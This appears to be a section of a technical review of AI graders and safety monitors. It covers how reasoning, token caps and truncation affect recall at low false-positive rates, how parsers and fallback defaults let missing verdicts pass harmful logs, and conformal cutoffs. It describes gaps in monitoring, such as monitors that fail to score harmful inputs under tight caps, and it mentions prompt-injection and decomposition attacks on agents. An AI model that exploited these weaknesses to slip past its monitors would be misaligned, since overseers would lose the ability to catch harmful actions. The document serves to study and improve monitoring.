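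If the reward is the grader's probability instead of its verdict, order can matter even when the verdict stays the same. In four of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, including the one for order, a typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict on 19 to 24% of prompts. They point out that such shifts would change a training reward.

### Graders cut off midway

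None of the six studies cuts off a grader's reasoning midway and demands a verdict. *S1Arena-MM* did this for some judging tasks but reported the results only within broader averages. Laddha and colleagues came close by accident when models that always reason used up all 10 tokens before reaching a verdict, so they tested those models only with the larger budget. They left budgets between 10 and 8,192 tokens to future work.

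The closest evidence is probably Villuri and colleagues' 924 pairs, where the judges were about to write something other than a verdict and the software took one anyway. This is like cutting off a grader's reasoning after zero tokens. But a grader cut off partway through has unfinished reasoning to draw on, which these judges did not, and that reasoning could help or mislead it.

A later cut could produce a different kind of order error. If the grader examines the answers in turn and the budget runs out after the first, it might choose the first answer when it found no mistake there and the unchecked second answer when it found one. To test this, a company could show each pair in both orders, force a verdict at several points in the reasoning, and count the reversals at each point. If reversals peak after the grader has finished one answer but before it starts the other, the cut is causing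 them.

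## Safety monitors with short, cut or no reasoning

For a grader that chooses between two answers, both kinds of mistake are usually about equally bad. A safety monitor reads traffic that is nearly all harmless, so even a small rate of false alarms can overwhelm the people who check its flags. Reasoning therefore has a different value for a monitor than for a grader.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

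Suppose the company's agents produce 100,000 logs a day, 100 of them harmful, and its reviewers can check about 1,000 flagged logs a day. A monitor that flagged 1% of the harmless logs would raise 999 false alarms, enough to fill the reviewers' day. So the company must set the monitor's threshold high enough to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%. Recall at that threshold is then the measure that matters, because accuracy is uninformative when harm is this rare.

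*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured the error rates of a guard model, a monitor trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The table applies those rates to this traffic.

| Guard and threshold | False positive rate | Recall | False alarms a day | Harmful logs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, default threshold | 15.3% | 76.9% | 15,285 | 77 |
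| With reasoning, strict threshold | 1% | 13.8% | 999 | 14 |
| Without reasoning, strict threshold | 1% | 40.0% | 999 | 40 |

At the default threshold, the guard catches the most attacks, but reviewers would have to read about 200 flagged logs for each attack they found. At the strict threshold, the guard catches nearly three times as many attacks without reasoning as with it.

Benchmarks tend to hide the problem because they contain a far higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does. At the default threshold, 83% of the guard's flags would be correct if half the cases were harmful, but only 0.5% would be correct on the company's traffic. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore reports recall at a false positive rate of at most 10% instead of the popular F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

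### Reading the label after every token

Chegini and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on spotting unsafe text and on hallucination detection, which here means deciding whether a supplied document supports an answer. After the model finished reasoning, the software appended the opening of an answer field and compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. Without reasoning, it appended the opening straight away. Many systems use this same readout to force a verdict.

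They also stopped the reasoning after every token and read the label probabilities each time, in effect forcing a verdict at every possible budget. For one harmless prompt, Llama-3-8B gave "unsafe" a probability of 9% at first and 99% by the end, so cutting the reasoning early would have avoided a false alarm. Averaged over all the false alarms, the probability rose steadily towards certainty in several models and on both tasks.

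They conclude that reasoning systematically inflates confidence in errors. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they cover only harmless cases that ended as false alarms. Those cases had to finish above 50% wherever they started, and the averages leave out cases in which reasoning removed a false alarm. Without reasoning, the same Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless examples. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and created 63 new false alarms.

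The comparison of recall doesn't have this weakness, since it covers every case. These are the averages over the safety datasets.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, without | Recall at 1% false positives, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned as a guard | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, not fine-tuned | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
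| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 32B | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |

Reasoning lowered recall in all five models, by 2 to 26 points. Its effect on accuracy was less consistent than the study's summary implies, since two of the models became less accurate. The gain in accuracy was clearer in hallucination detection, where Lynx, a specialised 8-billion-parameter model, rose from 71.9% to 83.0%, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 46.5% to 35.4%.

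The rise in confidence from 9% to 99% on one prompt occurred in the Llama model without fine-tuning, which lost only about 2 points of recall. So confidence can climb during false alarms without much loss of recall. The large loss appeared after the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples with written reasoning, which lowered its recall with reasoning by 15.7 points and raised its recall without reasoning by 8.2. Perhaps the training made the model rely too much on its reasoning, because reasoning in such data is written to support the correct label.

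### Why confident errors cost so much recall

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful logs, once with reasoning and once without.

| Probability of "harmful" | Harmless, with reasoning | Harmful, with reasoning | Harmless, without | Harmful, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 40 | 76 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 45 |
| Below 0.50 | 950 | 18 | 890 | 15 |

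Reasoning looks better at a threshold of 0.50 but worse under a 1% limit on false alarms. At 0.50, it reduces false alarms from 110 to 50 and harmful logs caught from 85 to 82. The 1% limit allows only 10 false alarms. Without reasoning, a threshold of 0.90 produces exactly 10 and catches 40 harmful logs. With reasoning, the top band of scores alone contains 40 harmless logs, so the threshold has to fall inside that band. If scores within the band are ordered randomly, the company catches about 19 harmful logs with 10 false alarms. If they all round to 1.00, no threshold can separate them and recall is zero.

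Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so pushing every score towards zero or one without changing the order would not affect it. The loss in recall comes from false positives ranked among the most confident flags and from tied scores.

Tied scores can be very common. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a reasoning guard that had 99.8% of its scores at zero or one and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false positive rate. Coarse scales also produce ties. In one of Pramod and colleagues' tests, a monitor that rated suspicion from 1 to 10 gave the top score to 63% of harmless transcripts, so any threshold that flagged anything had a false positive rate of at least 63%. When Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a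 number from 0 to 100, its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell to zero on several datasets. Label probabilities worked better on average, both with and without reasoning.

Guards that answer directly can also be confidently wrong. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, which classifies without reasoning, separated safe from unsafe text well but made comparatively many errors with over 90% confidence. A company therefore can't assume that switching reasoning off will give it usable scores.

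### Averaging the two scores

Chegini and colleagues got good results from averaging a monitor's score with reasoning and its score without reasoning. This helps when their errors differ. Suppose a harmless log scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.20 without, while a harmful log scores 0.99 and 0.80. The scores with reasoning are identical, but the averages are about 0.60 for the harmless log and 0.90 for the harmful one.

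Averaging helped most clearly in hallucination detection. At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B's recall on questions about COVID-19 was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average of the two scores. On the safety datasets, averaging kept recall within about 3 points of the recall without reasoning for all five models tested, and accuracy close to that of the better mode. The company would still have to pay for the reasoning, but the additional score costs almost nothing because it needs only one label.

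Telling models to answer "unsafe" only when they were at least 90% certain also helped. This raised QwQ-32B's recall on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%, though answering without reasoning still did better overall.

### A separate threshold for forced verdicts

If the probability of "unsafe" changes during the reasoning, a score of 0.90 at token 200 doesn't mean the same thing as 0.90 at the end. A threshold chosen using finished reasoning may therefore be wrong for forced verdicts. The following invented example shows what could happen to the company's monitor if 20 of 50 harmful logs get natural verdicts and 30 get forced ones.

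| Verdicts | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Harmful logs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.95 | 1% | 60% | 12 of 20 |
| Forced, same threshold | 0.95 | 0.1% | 10% | 3 of 30 |
| Forced, own threshold | 0.60 | 1% | 40% | 12 of 30 |

The forced verdicts in this example contain useful information, but few of their scores reach 0.95 before the reasoning is cut. The company could catch nine more attacks by setting a separate threshold for forced verdicts.

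The error could also go the other way. A monitor might list several suspicious steps before it checks whether they have an innocent explanation. Cutting the reasoning between the list and the check would give harmless logs high scores, and the shared threshold would produce too many false alarms. Chegini and colleagues don't show which error is more common, because they followed the scores only for false alarms and did not report recall for reasoning stopped partway. Their method could easily measure this if someone also applied it to harmful cases.

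Setting the additional threshold requires many harmless logs, which the company has, but no labelled attacks. The earlier test of 1,000 logs had 170 harmless ones with forced verdicts, and 1% of 170 is fewer than two logs. The company would want several thousand such logs, all cut at the budget it uses in practice and with the same closing words. The cost-weighted threshold of 4.8% needs the same check because it assumes that the monitor's score is a true probability.

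### Guards trained to reason in one sentence

Guard models can also be trained to give brief reasoning. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, an NVIDIA study, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write an explanation for each training example and then rewrite it to fit limits of one to ten sentences. The original explanations averaged 15 sentences and about 300 tokens, and the one-sentence versions averaged about 15 tokens. The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the different versions and scored each model by F1, where 1 is perfect.

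| Guard | Standard safety tests | New rules that overlap with training | New rules that can contradict training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 |
| One sentence | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| Full-length reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 |

On standard tests, one sentence of reasoning did as well as fifteen. It added 35% to the time per case, compared with 171% for full reasoning. Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern.

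This does not show that a company can cut a guard's reasoning after 15 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the short version from the correct label and the full explanation, so its one sentence could give the decisive reason. For the invented log, that sentence might be "Harmful, because the agent sends customer records to an outside address," while the first 15 tokens of a long chain might be "The agent has been asked to repair a failing test, so I will begin". A guard trained on the short versions also learns to reach its verdict after one sentence, whereas one trained on long explanations learns to reach it after many.

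Short reasoning did worse on the rules in the last column, which a guard is first given when it makes the decision. For example, a games company might permit slurs that the training data labels as harmful. The gap of 0.045 between one-sentence and full reasoning is a little over twice the standard deviation of the full-reasoning guard's scores across repeated runs (0.020). The study also reports F1, so it can't show whether one-sentence reasoning avoids the loss of recall at 1% false positives.

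Sreedhar and colleagues also trained a guard on a mixture of examples, half with reasoning and half without, so that users could turn its reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, it scored 0.847 on the standard tests, higher than the guard trained without any reasoning. When time is short, a company would probably do better to turn off such a guard's reasoning than to start a long chain of reasoning and cut it off.

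### Guards that match reasoning without writing any

Na tested the need for reasoning more directly by training the same model on the same 127,465 examples, with and without the written explanations. For a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters, average F1 was 81.35 out of 100 with reasoning and 81.42 without. LeanGuard, a classifier a third of that size that outputs only labels, scored 82.90. At a 1% false positive rate, LeanGuard had a recall of 44.8% and a reasoning guard only 10.1%. These were different kinds of model, so the comparison within single models by Chegini and colleagues is better evidence that the reasoning itself is responsible for the lower recall.

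Na argues that the guard's verdict is effectively set before it reasons. Regenerating the reasoning several times and taking a majority vote changed the verdict on only about 5% of inputs. A probe of the guard's internal activity also gave an average confidence in "harmful" of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict.

If this is right, cutting a guard's reasoning should usually do little harm. But repeated verdicts are weak evidence that the guard had decided before it started reasoning. A model that has to work out 17 × 24 will also get 408 every time. The probe is better evidence, although an average can stay steady while individual scores move in opposite directions. One score rose from 9% to 99%.

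LeanGuard needed only 512 tokens of input to match the reasoning guard, but Na notes that most public benchmarks are short or put the decisive content early. A 40-step log with an upload at step 31 is unlike those benchmarks. Na expects reasoning to help with rules that have several steps and decisions that require looking something up, and checking the upload address fits that description fairly well.

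*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, a guard that can give a verdict without first writing an explanation, but can produce one on request. In six of nine comparisons, it identified the unsafe words in a prompt better than the reasoning model it learned from. Its explanations closely resemble that model's, but this doesn't establish that they describe how LR-Guard reached its own verdicts.

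### Whether harder tasks need more reasoning

Hallucination detection provides some of the best evidence that monitors can benefit from reasoning. On FinanceBench, where the model has to check answers about financial documents, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 60.2% to 89.5%. Recall rose from 19.0% to 53.4% at a 5% false positive rate, and from 10.2% to 15.8% at a 1% rate. So reasoning doesn't always reduce recall at low false positive rates, since a model that can barely do the task without reasoning has little recall to lose.

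Results on agent transcripts are mixed. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts with two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless one at a time. In a prompt injection, a malicious instruction arrives in something the agent reads, such as an email. For decomposition attacks, they tested four monitor prompts, each in two versions that differed only in whether the monitor reasoned step by step before giving a score.

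| Monitor model | Increase in output tokens | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 49 to 80 times | +0.013 to +0.036 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38 to 113 times | −0.024 to −0.004 |

With one prompt, reasoning raised Qwen3.6's output from 156 to 17,577 tokens per transcript, and the model became slightly worse at ranking harmful transcripts above harmless ones. Most of the monitors already had an AUC above 0.9 without reasoning, so they had little room to improve.

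AUC also doesn't measure when the flag comes. The researchers marked a window in each attack, from the agent's first harmful commitment until it completed its goal, and counted how often the monitor's first flag fell inside that window. For one prompt on Gemma, reasoning raised this share from 13.6% to 26.1%. On Qwen3.6, reasoning didn't raise it for any of the four prompts.

What the monitor was asked to judge mattered far more. On prompt injections, Gemma had an AUC of 0.521, close to chance, when it rated the intent of the whole conversation, and 0.985 when it rated the agent's latest action in the same transcript. As with safety graders, better instructions are probably worth trying before a hundredfold increase in tokens.

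OpenAI gives similar advice about its reasoning classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the developer supplies. The classifier can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025). *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it for subtle policies, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where speed matters less than the quality of the label and its explanation. A monitor that has to approve each action before an agent takes it will often not meet the last condition.

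### Monitors that read another model's unfinished reasoning

A monitor can also finish its own reasoning but have to judge another model's before that model has finished. Reading a model's chain of thought often improves monitoring substantially, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes, but the chain can leave out what influenced the model. A monitor that reads the chain while the model is still writing can intervene sooner, but it sees less of the reasoning.

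*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks each step of a reasoning chain as it appears and stops the model at the first unsafe one. A step counts as "unsafe" if the reasoning is faulty, for instance if it misreads the question, makes an invalid inference or loops endlessly, even if its content is harmless. The monitor located the first such step with 92% accuracy and let about 98% of valid chains continue. If a company ran 100,000 valid chains a day, the monitor would wrongly interrupt about 2,000 of them, which might be tolerable if software restarts the model but not if a person has to check each interruption.

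Monitoring is difficult partly because a model may write down a wrong idea and then reject it. The monitor's instructions include rules against flagging such exploration. Even a real error isn't always a good reason to stop, since models in the mathematics experiments usually recovered from planted errors when they could continue.

Pramod and colleagues found a similar problem in monitors that follow an agent's transcript as it unfolds. The researchers edited copies of harmful transcripts so that the agent refused where it had originally taken its first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these copies, although their thresholds allowed a false positive rate of only 10% on ordinary harmless transcripts. The monitors had flagged the preparation before the refusal, such as drafting a phishing email that the agent then declined to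 send, and rarely flagged the refusal itself.

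## Audits of pipelines in which the verdict never arrives

When reasoning uses up a token cap that also covers the answer, the monitor returns an empty string instead of a verdict. The result then depends on fallback code that was probably written for a rarer problem, such as a garbled reply. For example, if the monitor should return a risk score from 0 to 1, the code might substitute 0 whenever it finds no number in the reply. This prevents a garbled reply from crashing the system, but it also gives a log the monitor didn't finish checking the same score as one it checked and found safe. OpenAI marks truncated responses as incomplete, but code that reads only the text ignores the mark.

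### Safety scorers with no room to answer

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model rated the risk of 100 prompts, half of them harmful, and had to reply with only a number.

With a cap of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score, because they used all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning and sent back empty replies. With a cap of 500, o3 and o4-mini scored every prompt, Gemini scored 99 of them, and all three separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly (an AUC of 1.000). The failure at 16 tokens therefore came entirely from the cap.

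Leong's software replaced empty replies with 1.0, the score for "unsafe", so in an early trial several models seemed to rate every prompt as dangerous. Leong at first attributed this to the models' training. The opposite default would have let every harmful prompt through, and neither default produces an error message.

Leong has no data on how often companies use caps this small, but 16 tokens is a reasonable cap for a judge that doesn't reason. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 16-token cap for judges that returned only a score and a 512-token cap for those that gave an explanation first. These caps cut off just 0.1 to 0.8% of replies. A company that kept the 16-token cap when it upgraded to a reasoning model could lose every score.

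### Harmful inputs needed a larger cap

Leong also varied the cap for o3 at low reasoning effort and fitted a curve to the share of inputs that received a valid score. For a cap of $T$ tokens,

$$P(T)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(T-T_{50})}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the cap at which half the inputs receive a score and $k$ sets how steeply the share rises. For harmless inputs, $T_{50}$ was 46 tokens (95% interval 41 to 51) and $k$ was 0.173. For harmful ones, $T_{50}$ was 117 tokens (104 to 129) and $k$ was 0.047. These values give the following shares.

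| Cap (tokens) | Harmless inputs scored | Harmful inputs scored |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 50% | 3% |
| 59 | 90% | 6% |
| 80 | 99.7% | 15% |
| 117 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 164 | nearly 100% | 90% |

The measured share of harmful inputs scored within 80 tokens was 13%, close to the curve. A company that chose this cap by testing ordinary traffic would see almost no missing scores, but the monitor would fail to score about 85% of harmful inputs like these.

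The harmful inputs may have taken more reasoning because of their length or form, rather than their harmfulness. The harmless inputs were simple queries, while the harmful ones had a string of characters added to the end. The curves also cover only one model, and many of the points are based on only 10 to 30 inputs. In a company's agent logs, harmful and harmless cases might be equally long, and the gap could be much smaller.

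### Unreadable verdicts and enforced formats

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 80 prompts, ten times in each order. Its thinking budget was 128 tokens, the smallest it accepts, and its whole response was capped at 4,096 tokens. About 24% of its replies contained no readable verdict, compared with almost none from Claude Haiku 4.5. The failed replies reached the cap during the visible text, before the verdict that was due at the end.

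Explanations for this task normally take a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari therefore blames a repetition loop, in which a model writes the same text over and over, and thinks the tiny thinking budget triggered it. That is plausible, but the model may instead have continued its reasoning in the answer, as models did when Wu and colleagues cut them off early. Reading the failed replies should show which happened.

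The failures were not spread evenly. One comparison failed on all ten runs and dropped out of the results. If each reply had an independent 24% chance of failing, that would happen to about one comparison in 1.6 million. Most comparisons also kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, but only 27% would if failures were independent. Some prompts must therefore have caused far more failures than others, though Ayyagari could not identify a type of prompt behind them.

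The remedy was to enforce a structured format for each reply, with an explanation field followed by a verdict field that accepted only "A", "B" or "tie". Unreadable verdicts fell to about zero, and in the main study at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge on every benchmark. It isn't clear why this worked so well. As Ayyagari points out, a loop inside the explanation field would still run to the cap, so the format probably also made the model less likely to loop.

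Enforcing a format makes verdicts readable, but it doesn't show that they are correct. A comparison that used to produce a failed reply, which warned that something had gone wrong, now produces an "A" that looks like any other. Ayyagari cites evidence that restricting the format can change how a model reasons, and the study measured whether verdicts were repeatable, not whether they were correct. A company could use a normal thinking budget to rerun the comparisons that used to fail, then check whether the verdicts match the enforced ones.

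A judge can also give a readable verdict after very little checking. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each correct mathematics solution and left the final answer unchanged. Three judges approved 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals.

An enforced format would not have recovered the scores missing at 16 tokens either, because the format governs the visible answer and those models had no tokens left to write one.

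### Labels found in unfinished text

The parser, the code that extracts a verdict from each reply, can also record a verdict that the judge never gave. The one Laddha and colleagues used first looks for a verdict in a box, in bold or after a label such as "verdict:". As a last resort, it takes the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. They used it for caps of both 10 and 8,192 tokens. If a judge with 10 tokens began, "I need to check whether the solution is correct", the parser would record an approval.

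The parser in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) also takes the last matching label, so that a judge can discuss both labels before choosing one. This is sensible for finished replies, but in a truncated reply the last label might be one the judge was about to reject. If the parser finds no label, it records the verdict as missing and never fills it in.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses a stricter parser, which doesn't infer verdicts from free text and treats conflicting decisions as invalid. The benchmark also reports the share of valid verdicts separately from the share of replies that follow the requested format exactly, so readers can tell a badly formatted verdict from a missing one.

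A tight token cap makes such errors more likely. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave all 25 of its judges the same cap of 1,024 tokens, partly because a judge that writes a preamble can exhaust a smaller cap in mid-sentence, and the software then keeps the fragment as the judge's answer.

### What each default does to a monitor

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 inputs, 20 of them harmful, and returns no verdict on 5% of the harmless inputs (49) and 40% of the harmful ones (8). Only 5.7% of verdicts are missing overall. To isolate the effect of the missing verdicts, suppose also that every verdict the monitor does return is correct.

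| Treatment of missing verdicts | Harmful inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as "safe" | 12 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 60% | 0% |
| Count as "unsafe" | 20 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 100% | 5% |
| Exclude from the results | 12 of 12 | 0 of 931 | 100% | 0% |

Defaulting to "safe" passes 8 of the 20 harmful inputs. Excluding the missing verdicts makes the monitor look perfect, although it never judged those eight. Exclusion makes sense only in a report, because in a live system the agent's action either goes ahead or doesn't. If the software skips a missing verdict, the action usually goes ahead, just as it would under a default of "safe".

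A score of 0.5, the monitor's equivalent of a tie, isn't neutral either. It counts as "harmful" under the earlier cost-based threshold of 0.048 and as "harmless" under a strict threshold of 0.95.

The better default for a missing verdict depends on how often the inputs without one are harmful. Here 8 of the 57 are harmful, or 14%, compared with 2% of all inputs. With the earlier penalties of 100 units for a missed harm and 5 for a false alarm, treating all 57 as "safe" gives a total penalty of 800 units, and treating them as "unsafe" gives 245. But if the monitor failed to return a verdict on only 5% of harmful inputs, the same rate as for harmless ones, the missing group would contain one harmful input and 49 harmless ones. The total penalty would then be 100 units for "safe" and still 245 for "unsafe".

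Rarer harm has a similar effect. The company's agents produce 100,000 logs a day, 100 of them harmful. At the original failure rates, about 5,000 harmless logs and 40 harmful ones would have no verdict. Flagging them all would give reviewers about 5,000 logs a day when they can check only 1,000, and passing them all would miss the 40 harmful ones. Neither default is acceptable, so the company has to reduce the number of missing verdicts.

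Retrying, the obvious way to do that, may achieve little if nothing else changes. In Verma, Saha and colleagues' *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), six judges scored tool calls planned by other models. When a judge returned no usable verdict, the researchers retried twice and recovered fewer than 5% of the persistent failures. At that rate, retries in the example would probably recover none of the eight harmful inputs.

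A retry with a larger cap is more promising, but it would still waste the tokens from the first attempt. If the model can't see its cap, setting a larger one from the start uses fewer tokens, because chains that would have finished anyway stop at the same point as before.

### Missing verdicts in grades

Missing grades can bias a comparison in either direction. Suppose a grader compares a new model with an old one on 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. If the grader always finished its reasoning, the new model would win on 42 of the easy questions and 12 of the hard ones, a win rate of 54%. But the grader runs out of tokens on 30 of the hard questions, and the new model wins on 3 of the other 10.

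| Treatment of the 30 missing verdicts | New model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Exclude them | 64% |
| Count them as ties | 60% |
| Count them as losses for the new model | 45% |
| Count them as wins for the new model | 75% |

Excluding the missing verdicts overstates the new model's quality because it mostly removes questions where that model does badly. Counting them as ties pulls any result towards 50%, which only partly corrects the error here. The last two rows are worst-case bounds, so the true win rate must lie between them whatever the missing verdicts would have been.

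Verma and colleagues excluded the roughly 3.3% of judge calls that still had no verdict after both retries. These calls were concentrated among the longest outputs from two of the five models under evaluation. The researchers still expect no systematic bias, because the failures were spread evenly across workflow types and difficulty levels. That is only partly reassuring, since long outputs could be harder to judge than short ones at the same difficulty level. The effect on the overall averages is probably small because so few calls are missing, but it could be larger for those two models.

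In the study by Taşaltı and colleagues, judges assess each solution three times, with up to 16,384 tokens per judgement. A judgement that runs out of tokens counts as neither approval nor rejection. A solution passes only if approvals outnumber rejections, so it fails if all three judgements run out, even with no rejections. The researchers therefore recalculate the results with every unfinished judgement counted as an approval. This gives an upper bound on how much the token budget lowered the score, because some of those judgements would have ended in rejection.

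Xu and colleagues similarly assumed that every truncated case was as biased as possible, and their results changed by less than 0.02. This worst-case bound is tight when fewer than 1% of cases are missing. The monitor in the example has no verdict for only 5.7% of inputs overall, but it has none for 40% of the harmful ones, so its recall could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

Some verdicts are missing because the provider blocks the reply. Bellibatlu and colleagues record these refusals separately from unreadable replies. They leave refusals out of the main score but count an unreadable reply as a disagreement, since the judge did complete a response. The rate of unreadable replies was between 0 and 11% for nearly every combination of judge and task. The two exceptions, 22% and 43%, both came from one Claude Sonnet model, and the 43% run stopped early because the researchers' account ran out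 of credit.

The same Sonnet model refused about a quarter of its calls to compare passages about COVID-19. A Claude Opus model refused about 5%, and the other judges refused none. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that refusals fall disproportionately on sensitive topics, so they also report worst-case bounds. The problem could be worse for a safety monitor, because its most important inputs are also the most likely to trigger a provider's filter.

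### Reporting how many replies hit the cap

A study may state its token cap without reporting how many replies reached it. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, found this omission in a study of mathematical reasoning that capped replies at 512 tokens. To estimate the missing figure, Cochran ran one of that study's models on 500 competition problems with four caps.

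| Cap (tokens) | Chains cut off | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 45.0% | 472 |
| 600 | 36.0% | 470 |
| 1,280 | 3.2% | 471 |
| 4,096 | 0.4% | – |

The median barely changes, so it does not show that the smallest cap cuts off nearly half the chains. Under the 600-token cap, a model that writes longer chains scored only 34.0% on school arithmetic, far below its real ability. Cochran says this figure "measures the instrument". These are mathematics results, but a monitor's recall could be just as misleading if the company reported only the cap and the typical reply length.

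Ayyagari sets a useful limit by stopping the experiment if more than 1% of the verdicts in a run are unreadable. A limit on the overall rate would not be enough for a monitor. Suppose the company reduced missing verdicts to 0.5% of harmless logs but still lost 40% of harmful ones. If 100 of 100,000 logs were attacks, about 540 logs (0.54%) would have no verdict. That is below the 1% limit, even though the monitor would have failed to judge 40 of the 100 attacks. To catch this, the company would have to run known attacks through the monitor and report their missing-verdict rate separately.

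## Trials of remedies: guarantees, abstention and training for budgets

An enforced format can ensure that the monitor returns a verdict, but the company still has to decide whether to act on it. Having another model read the unfinished reasoning, or averaging the scores with and without reasoning, may improve the verdict but doesn't limit how often it is wrong. Some remedies set that limit by calibrating a threshold on cases with known answers. Others let the monitor return "undecided" and pass the log on, or retrain it to reason better within its budget.

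### A cutoff with a bound on errors

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps an average error rate below a chosen limit. Suppose the company knows the true status of 19 logs and wants its software to act on a wrong verdict in at most 10% of cases.

1. It cuts the monitor off on all 19 logs at the usual budget and forces a verdict on each.
2. It records an uncertainty score for every verdict and marks the wrong ones.
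3. It adds one to the number of logs and takes 10% of the result, which gives 2. The cutoff is the second-lowest score among the wrong verdicts.
4. On new logs, the software acts only on verdicts that score below the cutoff.

If the wrong verdicts score 0.22, 0.41, 0.58, 0.77 and 0.93, the cutoff is 0.41 and the software accepts only the one that scores 0.22. If 9 of the 14 correct verdicts also score below 0.41, the software acts on 10 of the 19 verdicts and withholds the other 9.

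The bound follows from a short argument. Put a new log together with the 19. If it comes from the same source, it is equally likely to be any of the 20. It causes an error only if its verdict is wrong and scores below the cutoff, in which case it must be one of the two lowest-scoring wrong verdicts among the 20. At most two logs fit that description, so the probability is at most 2/20. With $n$ logs and a limit of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the $j$-th lowest score among the wrong verdicts, where

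$$j=\lfloor (n+1)\alpha\rfloor,\qquad P(\text{acting on a wrong verdict})\le\frac{j}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The bound holds however inaccurate the monitor is, though a poor monitor will have more of its verdicts withheld.

In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) tried this on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B and a total cap of about 4,000 tokens. They first trained the model to work within the cap, then calibrated a cutoff with a 6.5% limit on wrong answers that pass. With 300 calibration problems, that limit allows at most 18 wrong answers to pass, which gives a bound of 19/301, or 6.3%.

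| Problems and rule | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, every valid answer | 41.4% | 18.9% | 39.7% |
| DAPO, with cutoff | 33.9% | 7.1% | 59.0% |
| Omni-MATH, every valid answer | 29.3% | 30.3% | 40.3% |
| Omni-MATH, with cutoff | 16.7% | 5.8% | 77.5% |

The 7.1% on DAPO is above the limit but consistent with the guarantee, which covers the average over many calibrations and not each one. When Chen and Li redivided the problems 2,000 times, the average was 6.4% on DAPO and 6.3% on Omni-MATH.

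The limit also applies to wrong answers as a share of all problems, so the error rate among accepted answers can be higher. On Omni-MATH, about 26% of the answers that passed the cutoff were wrong. Certifying the error rate among accepted answers takes more evidence, and on Omni-MATH it succeeded in only 3 of 72 attempts, all with a permitted error rate of 30%.

Harm is so rare that a monitor could satisfy almost any overall limit on errors by always answering "harmless". The company should calibrate on known attacks and limit the share of attacks the monitor misses. It needs at least 19 attacks for a 5% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit. With only the minimum number, the cutoff must be strict enough to withhold the verdict on every calibration attack that the monitor would otherwise miss.

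Chen and Li's uncertainty score uses all the text the model writes after its reasoning closes. It averages the surprise (negative log-probability) of the least likely tenth of those tokens. On Omni-MATH, this separated right from wrong answers better than the surprise of the final answer alone, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.63. In one case the model gave a wrong integer a probability above 99.9999%, but the text before it contained enough unlikely tokens for the score's cutoff to reject the answer. If a monitor is allowed to write only one label after its reasoning, there is no surrounding text to score.

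### A bound on a monitor's false alarms

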